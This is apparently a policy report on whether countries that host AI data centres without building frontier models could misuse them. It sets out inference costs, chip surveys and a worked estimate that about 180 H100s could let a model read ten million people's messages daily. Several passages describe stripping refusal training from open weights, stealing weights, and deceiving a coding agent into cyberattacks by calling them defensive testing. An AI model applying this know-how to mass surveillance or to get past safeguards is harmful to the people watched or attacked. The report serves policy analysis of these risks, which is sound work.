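# Misuse of AI computing power by countries that run large models but do not develop them

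## How a country can run large models without building them, and why that might be dangerous

Running a large AI model takes far fewer resources than building one. Many countries own or host data centres that can run large models, although none of their companies builds frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Almost all the firms that build them are in the United States and China. A *host country* is one that has these data centres but no frontier developer. Its government could use the data centres to watch its population, break into foreign networks, produce propaganda or plan military operations. It could also use them to run hospitals and tax offices. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this capacity is a danger in itself, and about whether controls on chips, models or data centres could reduce the danger.

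### Training, weights and inference

A large model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires scarce specialist staff. After training, the weights no longer change, and chips use them to compute responses to requests, a process called inference.

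In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it came close to the frontier models of the day on popular benchmarks. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, gives a single command that starts it on eight Nvidia B300 chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100 chips, at $64 an hour for the whole set, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software was started. Renting those chips continuously for a year would cost about $560,000.

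The number of chips needed depends largely on memory, because the chips must hold all the weights at once. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, and the files that Hyperstack downloaded came to 1,561 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so twenty of them could barely store the model, and the other twelve in a 32-chip system provide the memory needed to run it. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports running the model on only 16 chips, since each H200 holds 141 gigabytes. It also reports that one of two serving programs failed on this hardware because of a memory bug, so the user had to switch to the other. A competent systems engineer can therefore run the model, but training one requires a research laboratory.

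These figures are for one copy of the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer trains a model once and users then run many copies of it, and running more copies at the same time takes more chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) treats training as a large, infrequent capital expense and inference as a running cost that grows with use. A government that wanted a model to read every message sent in the country would pay far more than $560,000 a year, but it could add the capacity one rack at a time.

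### Four ways to get a model

Downloading open weights is the cheapest way for a country to run a large model it did not build. Once a government has the files on its own machines, only the people who run the data centre can see what it does with them, and developers cannot recall the weights after release. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can train the refusals out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. That model is several generations old, and researchers are trying to make newer ones harder to tamper with, though few attackers would be harder to stop than a government with engineers and time. Outsiders still have some control over the hardware, because a supplier can refuse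 to sell more chips and a foreign company that owns the data centre can refuse to do the government's work.

A government can instead contract with the developer of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, to run it in a data centre inside the country. The weights are then stored in the country, but the developer or its cloud partner operates the software. Depending on the contract, the developer may log every request or may have agreed not to monitor a ministry's traffic. It can stop the service as long as its own staff control the system, but that control is weaker abroad than at home. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and that hosting enough of the infrastructure gives a country leverage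 in a dispute. The paper is about risks to the United States, and Google's charitable arm funds the project, but the same powers would help a government that wanted an operator to ignore misuse.

A country that uses a foreign AI service over the network needs no large data centre at home. Its requests go to machines that the developer controls, so the developer can examine the requests and close the account. The developer's government can also intervene. In June 2026, a United States order led Anthropic, an American developer, to switch off two models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state. The attackers had told the model that the work was defensive security testing. Anthropic detected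 them late, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

The remaining way to get a model is to steal its weights. Kimi K3's files would fit on a single large hard drive, and so would those of a closed model of similar size. Whoever holds stolen weights can use them as privately as downloaded ones, and the developer can't switch them off. Many developers block harmful requests with filters that are separate software, so a copy of the weights alone doesn't include them. Brookings names foreign intelligence services and insiders among the likely thieves. Hosting a closed model abroad makes theft easier because it puts the weights within reach of the host government's agencies.

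The strongest models are closed, and their developers can usually monitor how they are used. A government that wants to hide its use of AI therefore has to run open models or steal a closed one. Open models trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means a government using its capacity to run models against its own people or other states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the uses that worry him most: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice to a ruler who wants more power. He adds that some of these have legitimate defensive uses, which makes misuse harder to define. A country under attack may run its air defence on the same chips, and a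 police force may lawfully search a suspect's messages. For democracies, Amodei rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but he finds the line for weapons and strategy harder to draw. The same division is a reasonable starting point for host countries.

Much of the concern about data centres abroad is about risks other than misuse by the host government, such as the chips, or the use of them, passing to a third country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, gives two examples. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A rule that prevents smuggling may do nothing to stop misuse by the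 host, because a government could account for every chip, turn away every Chinese customer and still use the machines to hunt its own dissidents.

For nearly all host countries, the separate worry that they will catch up and build frontier models themselves is remote. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and they think smaller states could control inference but not train frontier models. The argument about misuse does not depend on catching up, because it is about what a government can do with a model that someone else made.

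### The argument that the capacity is itself a risk

Amodei states the argument most directly, in one paragraph of his essay. He ranks the actors he fears, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, "non-democratic countries with large datacenters", and AI companies. He writes that the countries in the third group pose less risk than China because they cannot advance the frontier, but that their governments could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI inside for their own ends. In a footnote, he adds that these data centres pose little risk unless they are very large, and that there are arguments for building them, particularly if companies from democracies control them. He advises caution about very large ones in countries with weak legal protections.

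Anthropic's May 2026 paper on China gives a reason to take this danger seriously, though it makes no separate case against host countries. Authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that dependence. Police officers and informers need pay and sometimes refuse orders. A government needs fewer of them if software can read messages and compile lists.

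Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendations that Washington tighten chip controls on its Chinese competitors, stop them from training on the outputs of American models, and promote exports of American AI. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but finds it "curious" that the essay ranks AI companies below other autocracies, and regards the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from outside Anthropic.

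Neither text sets the argument out step by step. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

*The chips are there.* The government must own, or be able to take over, enough computing power to matter. Only some countries meet this condition. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference and a "Compute Desert" with neither, and says that data centres in most nations lack the processors for advanced inference. Counting chips also requires a common unit. American export rules use total processing performance, or TPP: the trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Surveys often convert a country's stock into H100 equivalents, the number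 of H100 chips with the same computing power. Both units measure speed but not memory, which also affects how many chips a model needs. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and Kimi K3 ran on half as many H200s as H100s.

*More computation yields more capability.* The argument depends heavily on this premise, because if eight chips can run a near-frontier model, almost any government can have one, and a large data centre adds to the danger only if the extra chips make the model more useful. A government could use them to run thousands of copies at once, each reading different messages or probing a different network. It could also spend more computation on each task, which is called inference scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to systems that work through a problem at length before answering. If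 neither approach helps much with the work of a secret police force or a hacking unit, most of the reason to worry about large sites in particular disappears.

*Good enough models are available.* Kimi K3's benchmark scores support this, but such scores are a rough guide, and what is good enough depends on the task. Sorting intercepted messages by political opinion requires a far less capable model than finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended network. The supply of new open models could shrink, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, but the models already released would remain in circulation.

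When a government misuses a model at home, no outsider may see it. This is most plausible where the government runs open weights in its own building to watch its own citizens. It is less plausible where a foreign company operates the site, as Amodei says is often the case, because the company's staff may notice and object. Attacks on other countries leave traces with the victims. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that intrusions by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, though this advantage for defenders may not last.

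If all four premises hold, a government has the means to misuse a model and a fair chance of hiding it. The premises don't show whether the government wants to do this, or how much a large model adds to the cameras, informers and spyware it may already have.

### Why a country might want the capacity anyway

On the opposing view, most of what data centres do is ordinary work such as translation, customer service, software, medical records and public administration. Brookings notes that running models close to users improves response times and saves bandwidth, and that some host countries offer abundant energy and quick permits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a country without its own computing capacity usually has to choose between running weak models on ordinary servers and sending its data to a foreign provider. Sending data abroad raises data protection problems, and restrictions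 meant to prevent misuse would push more countries into doing it.

Depending on foreign models is also a security risk. When Anthropic's two models became unavailable in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that if a country comes to use frontier AI to defend its power grid and hospitals, relying on models that a foreign government can withdraw leaves it seriously exposed. They recommend that small and middle powers secure control over inference and keep open-weight models as a hedge. By this reasoning, a government that buys chips and downloads Kimi K3 is taking a sensible precaution, and the purchase alone is not evidence of bad intent.

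Grogan recommends open weights to governments because no vendor can take them away, whatever its policies or finances. A hospital can therefore keep using its model even if a foreign government orders the vendor to cut off access, but so can a surveillance ministry. An outsider who sees only that a government has chips and has downloaded a model cannot tell which use it intends.

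## Surveys of which countries have the computing power

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the stock from sales figures, company accounts, satellite images and press releases. By most measures, the United States has the bulk of it. Host countries have a small share of the chips now running. One widely reported ranking gives the Gulf states very large totals, but almost all of that capacity is in data centres that do not exist yet.

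### Counting chips

Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it converts each chip by dividing the chip's advertised speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An Nvidia GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Real performance can fall short of the advertised speed.

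One of Epoch AI's datasets lists the location, owner and status of clusters, which are groups of chips wired together. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, though they think the overall distribution is representative. Based on this dataset, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* puts about three-quarters of the performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. All other countries, including Germany, Japan and France, share the remaining tenth or so.

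Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a second dataset, which estimates who owns AI chips. It starts from estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced, then divides them among buyers using company accounts and analysts' estimates. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. All other owners, including smaller American cloud companies and every owner in a host country, therefore held less than a quarter. China's share is much lower here than in the cluster list, but the two datasets differ in date and method, and the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

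In September 2026 Epoch AI added estimates of chip use with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American developers. Together they used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, an estimated 1.74 million (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The world's total stock was then about 20 million, so the dataset leaves out the use of about 70% of it.

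### Counting countries

Another approach is to check where customers can rent AI chips. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins went through the websites and customer menus of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centres near one city) and noted which Nvidia chips it offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, had AI chips, and China and the United States together had 49 of those regions.

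They then sorted countries by their best chip. Besides the two big powers, fifteen countries offered the A100 or the H100, the chips most useful for training at the time. The researchers called this group the Compute North. Another thirteen, the Compute South, offered nothing better than the V100, a 2017 chip that was too slow for training but adequate for running the models of the day. They called the remaining countries the Compute Desert.

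A country labelled "Compute South" cannot necessarily run today's large models. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so just storing Kimi K3 would take about fifty of them. The census also recorded only whether a region offered a type of chip, and cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential. A later count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

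The Sovereign AI Index, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts AI projects that a government ties to national strategic interests and backs with substantial public money for chips, models or data. The first edition, in April 2026, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by the end of June, with just one project in 40% of those countries. Infrastructure such as data centres makes up 59% of all projects and 80% of those added in the first half of 2026.

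Investment is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. These sums include signed contracts and statements of intent as well as money already spent, so they are better evidence of what countries plan to build than of how many working chips they have.

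### The Gulf states

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which made headlines in August 2025, ranks the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the world's top three "AI superpowers". It lists the UAE as having 23.1 million H100 equivalents, more than the 20.2 million that *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, gives for the whole world in March 2026.

TRG took its figures from Epoch AI's cluster list, which includes planned sites. Two planned entries for Abu Dhabi total about 22.5 million H100 equivalents, nearly all of the UAE's score. One is part of the other, so the ranking probably counts some unbuilt capacity twice. The other scores also depend on planned sites. Three planned Saudi sites account for 7.1 of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million, and a single planned site accounts for 1.1 of India's 1.2 million.

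The Abu Dhabi project is real, but so far it is much smaller than planned. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus to be built by G42, an Abu Dhabi company that the department calls the UAE's national AI champion. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site's computing power as zero. In early December a G42 subsidiary finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI expects those buildings to hold about 253,000 H100 equivalents, and the full gigawatt to hold about 2 million in early 2028. Even the first two buildings would hold the equivalent of a little over 1%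 of the world's stock in March 2026.

The rest of the campus may never be built as planned. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites across the country. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. One proposal would put the most sensitive military work inside mountains, which suggests that at least some planners expect the network to serve the armed forces.

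A smaller site matters more for the question of misuse, because it already serves the government. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud as operational, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If they are GB200s, they equal about 10,000 H100s. One copy of Kimi K3 needs only eight to thirty-two chips. CNAS gives the site's budget as $3.54 billion, but the chips and their buildings would cost only about $300 million at Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE of about $30,000 per H100 equivalent. Most of the money must be for something else, so budgets are a poor guide to computing power.

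Saudi Arabia's largest entries in the cluster list are all plans. The Saudi company Humain intends to build as much as 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. DataVolt plans 1.5 gigawatts at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2028. The best evidence of chips already in place is old and limited. In the 2023 cloud census, one of the country's two cloud regions offered Nvidia V100 chips.

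### India, Malaysia and Brazil

India has eleven projects in the Sovereign AI Index, more than any other country, and added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026. The largest Indian plan in Epoch AI's list is for a private one-gigawatt data centre, which the conglomerate Reliance wants to open in Gujarat in 2027. India was the only country in the Compute North that is not usually classed as part of the Global North. Three of its nine cloud regions had AI chips in 2023, and one of those three offered the A100.

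Malaysia and Brazil were both in the Compute South. Malaysia had one cloud region, which offered V100s, and Brazil had five, one of which offered V100s. These figures are three years old and do not cover private data centres. That gap matters particularly for Malaysia, because Chinese companies reportedly train models on American chips located in Southeast Asia.

### Who controls the chips

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to what its government can do. Assessing any one site requires knowing where the chips are, who owns them, who operates the data centre and who uses it, and these often involve different countries.

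| Site | Location | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | Probably G42 | G42 with American companies | OpenAI |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government, as CNAS lists it | Oracle | Government and regulated industries |
| Adastra2 | Montpellier, France | GENCI, a public computing agency | CINES, a public computing centre | Researchers |

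If Abu Dhabi's rulers wanted to use Stargate UAE for themselves, they would have to take it from OpenAI, which would notice at once. They might prefer to put pressure on the company instead. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with the emirate's government and that funds in the region are discussing a stake in its next financing round. These ties may make it harder for OpenAI to refuse a request, but its staff would still know about it.

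The government is already the customer on the Sovereign AI Cloud. Depending on the contract, Oracle may not see the content of the government's work, but it knows who the customer is and can withdraw its service. Oracle must also obey American law, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world.

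A government can secretly run what it likes only if it has access to the site, the operators answer only to it, and the model's weights are on the machines. Adastra2 comes closest to meeting these conditions, although it has only 112 AI chips and is open to outside researchers. Controlling the staff matters more than owning the chips. A ministry that leases chips and employs its own engineers has more privacy than one that owns its chips and pays Oracle to run them.

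It is unclear how common such sites are. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power, which has the weakness already seen in Abu Dhabi's budget. Among projects described as being for AI, American companies operated 56% by value and domestic companies 19%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the other 25%. So between 19% and 44% of this investment might be in sites without a foreign operator. The dataset also ends before most of the projects in the CNAS index began.

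Domestic control may have increased since then. The share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. These projects may still use foreign technology, since Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. But a company that sold the chips has much less opportunity to see how they are used than one that runs the data centre.

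### What governments say they want

CNAS groups the motives into security, economic growth, culture and autonomy, and says they often overlap. South Korea wants to be among the top three AI powers and to rely less on foreign models. A Spanish minister said the country's projects serve the technological independence of Spain and Europe. Oracle and other contractors say Abu Dhabi aims to have the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027 and to keep sensitive data inside the emirate. G42's chief executive also talks about selling AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

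Some of the motives are openly military. CNAS lists defence and intelligence among the reasons for wanting secure access to advanced AI, and its index includes a French defence programme and a Ukrainian platform for defence data. Neither is evidence of misuse, but a country that builds for these purposes will want to let few outsiders into its facilities.

Woodward and Rogoyski make the most developed case for having the capacity, in their argument for control over inference. They do not think it is enough by itself, and also recommend negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models, capacity shared among neighbours, and ordinary cyber security.

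They concede that the danger of depending on foreign models lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. That weakens the case for buying a very large number of chips now, at least for defence, but a government still has reason to own some. If it waits until a foreign supplier cuts it off, it will have nothing to run its downloaded models on. A government is best protected when its own staff run open-weight models on its own premises, but misuse would also be hardest to detect there.

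### What the surveys miss

The cloud census left out Google's own chips and all government supercomputers. As a result, it placed Finland, whose one cloud region had no Nvidia AI chips, in the Compute Desert, although Finland hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. The UAE was also in the Compute Desert. Epoch AI's ownership data includes AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips, but it gives separate figures only for large American companies and for China, so it groups a host country's purchases with those of all other owners.

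Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export rules. Smuggling may also have moved chips out of some host countries and into others, but there is no comparable figure for them.

The largest gap in these surveys is how the chips are used. CNAS records a project's official purpose, and Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five developers use, but neither has data on what a government runs on the chips.

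A government that wanted to hide a cluster would have a fair chance of doing so. Richardson and colleagues note that some countries deliberately under-report their computing projects. Epoch AI finds data centres through news, company announcements and satellite images, but its list covered only 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. Satellites are good at finding large sites like Stargate UAE, but a smaller cluster could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. For example, 4,000 GB200 chips would draw about 8 megawatts by Epoch AI's figures, one twenty-fourth of what Stargate UAE's first two buildings will supply.

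## Calculations of how much work a given number of chips can do

An open-weight model running on about 180 H100 chips, a cluster small enough to hide in a commercial data centre, could read 7,500 words a day for each of ten million people. Writing takes more computing power than reading, and long or difficult tasks take more still. Published estimates of how many "digital workers" a stock of chips could support differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because researchers count workers in different ways.

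### The formula

The basic sum is a division:

copies running = computing power available ÷ computing power per copy

Here, a copy is one stream of work, such as a single conversation. An instance is one full set of weights loaded onto a group of chips. One instance can run many copies at once, so a site with twenty instances may be running thousands of copies.

Memory determines how many instances fit on a given number of chips. Besides the weights, each instance needs working memory for the text it has read and written so far. In most models, this memory grows with the length of the text. Most of Kimi K3's layers instead keep a record of fixed size, according to vLLM, so the model needs less memory for long documents.

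Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processors, limits how fast a model generates text. A model generates one token (a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long) at a time, and the chips must fetch weights from memory for every token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token. At four bits each, those weights take up 52 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 15 milliseconds to fetch them, but only about a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. If a chip serves one user at a time, its processors are therefore idle almost all the time.

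Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them for many requests. Kimi K3 needs large batches, because it divides most of its weights into 896 groups and uses only 16 of them for each token. In a small batch, the requests mostly need different groups, so few of the fetched weights are reused. That is probably one reason why Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips at once.

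Batching makes each copy slower. In vLLM's tests, a single user on sixteen GB300 chips got 118 tokens a second. In the settings that favoured volume, each chip produced more than 2,000 tokens a second, which would be over 32,000 for sixteen chips. The number of copies a given set of chips can run therefore depends on how fast the operator wants each copy to be.

Reading a token takes less chip time than writing one. A model can process all the tokens of a document in parallel, so it fetches its weights once for thousands of tokens, and the speed of the processors limits how fast it reads. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, when running an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on servers with eight H100s each, a server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. Moonshot also charges less for reading,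 at $3 per million tokens that Kimi K3 reads and $15 per million that it writes.

### Converting TPP to chips

An H100's speed on 8-bit numbers gives it a TPP of about 15,800. American export rules have used thresholds of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, and 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) also calculates the figure of 50,000.

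TPP is a poor guide to how much text a set of chips can generate, because it does not account for memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 5,070 H20s or 760 H100s. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server with eight H20s generated 5,700 tokens a second with a DeepSeek model. At that rate, 5,070 H20s would generate 3.6 million tokens a second, compared with 2.1 million for 760 H100s. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different text lengths and software versions. Still, a country that wanted only to run models, not train them, could get more out of a TPP allowance by buying chips with slow processors and plenty of memory.

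### Running a model with 2.8 trillion weights

Eighteen H100s have barely enough memory to hold 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each. Kimi K3's files are about a tenth larger than that because Moonshot stores some parts of the model, including the attention layers, at higher precision. Hyperstack's 32 H100s held these files and left room for working memory.

| H100s per instance | Basis | Instances on 760 H100s | Instances on 50,000 H100s |
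|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Weights only, at four bits | 42 | 2,777 |
| 32 | Hyperstack's system | 23 | 1,562 |
| 64 | Smallest group Moonshot recommends | 11 | 781 |

The setup in the bottom row has the fewest instances but would probably produce the most text. Each instance stores its own full set of weights, so fewer instances leave more memory for copies.

How much text a given number of chips can write depends on the speed of each chip. LMSYS's result for the DeepSeek model works out at about 2,800 tokens a second per H100. That model uses 37 billion weights per token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. If speed falls in proportion, Kimi K3 would write about 1,000 tokens a second per H100. vLLM's figure of 2,000 tokens a second on a GB300 suggests a similar speed, about 900 on an H100, because the GB300 has a little more than twice the H100's memory bandwidth. This assumes that vLLM counted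 only the tokens the model wrote.

At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 760 H100s would generate about 66 billion tokens a day, and 50,000 would generate about 4.3 trillion. If each copy of the model generated 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, the smaller cluster could run 38,000 copies at once and the larger one 2.5 million.

Chips generate fewer tokens in real services than in benchmarks, because demand rises and falls and the same chips must also process input. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own figures for its service, which generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours in February 2025. It used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, which are close relatives of the H100, so each chip generated about 1,070 tokens a second. Scaled to Kimi K3, the rate is about 380, which cuts the daily output to 25 billion tokens for 760 chips and 1.6 trillion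 for 50,000. Better software and steadier use can close part of this gap. vLLM reports a sustained 2,200 tokens a second per H200 for a DeepSeek model in conditions close to those of a real service.

### Reading the messages of ten million people

Suppose a government wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, for each of ten million people, roughly the population of Sweden. This would cover most people's messages, emails and posts. The total is 100 billion tokens a day, or 1.16 million a second. At LMSYS's reading speed, this takes about 22 servers, or 177 H100s. If the model also writes a 100-token note on each person every day, it needs about four more chips.

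Hyperstack's price implies a rate of $2 an hour per chip, so 180 chips would cost about $3.2 million a year, or 32 cents per person. A human reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words a day, so the same work would take 625,000 full-time readers.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

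| Assumption | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Base case | 180 |
| Speeds from DeepSeek's own service, with no reuse of earlier text | 290 |
| Kimi K3 instead of the DeepSeek model | 510 |
| Immediate reading at busy times, with three times the average traffic | 540 |
| As much writing as reading, so that the model can reason at length | 590 |
| 50,000 tokens per person, including transcripts of phone calls | 890 |

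The second row is based on DeepSeek's production speeds, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives as 73,700 tokens a second per server for reading and 14,800 for writing. The reading speed is higher than LMSYS's, but 56% of the text it counts had already been processed and could be taken from storage. People's new messages are mostly not in storage, so a surveillance system would read only about 32,000 tokens a second per server.

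If all five changes apply together, the requirement rises to about 38,500 H100s, which is more than 200 times the base case but still within 790 million TPP. The amount of reasoning makes a large difference, since sorting messages by topic takes only a few hundred chips, while producing a long analysis of everything each person writes takes a large data centre. Many languages take more tokens per word than English, which would raise these figures.

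Fewer chips would be needed if a small model read everything first and passed only the difficult cases to a large one. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues report that sending each question to the smallest model able to answer it cut computation by 62%. They tested ordinary chat and reasoning questions, so the saving on intercepted messages could be quite different. The price of a given level of AI performance has also dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

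For reading messages, at least, these numbers are hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that these data centres pose little risk unless they are very large. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, has more than fifty times the capacity that the base case requires, though this does not show how Abu Dhabi uses it. A limit on the number of chips would therefore have to be very low to prevent this kind of surveillance, and it would also rule out many ordinary uses.

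### Why published estimates differ

Several researchers have tried to express computing power as a number of workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI used for inference in 2025, and estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the model's daily tokens by a person's gives 80 million workers.

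That would be right only if a model needed as many tokens as a person to do the same job. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, and got only about 100,000. Estimates for the same chips can therefore be 100,000 or 80 million, depending on how a worker is defined.

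*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a projection made for the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, has the leading company running 300,000 copies in early 2027 on about 400,000 H100 equivalents. Each copy works at about twenty times human thinking speed, so together they do the thinking of about 6 million people, close to Epoch AI's figure of 7 million. The close match is partly luck, since Dean assumed a much larger model and specialised chips that did not yet exist. The number of copies also depends heavily on how fast each one runs. In Dean's worked example, a thousand of those chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

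*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million digital employees for the entire world in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. Its standard for an employee is much stricter, at 57.6 million tokens of output a month, or 100 tokens a second throughout a 40-hour week. Epoch AI uses a thinking speed of only about 8 tokens a second. One of the paper's methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers spend on AI services, so it measures demand more than what the chips could do.

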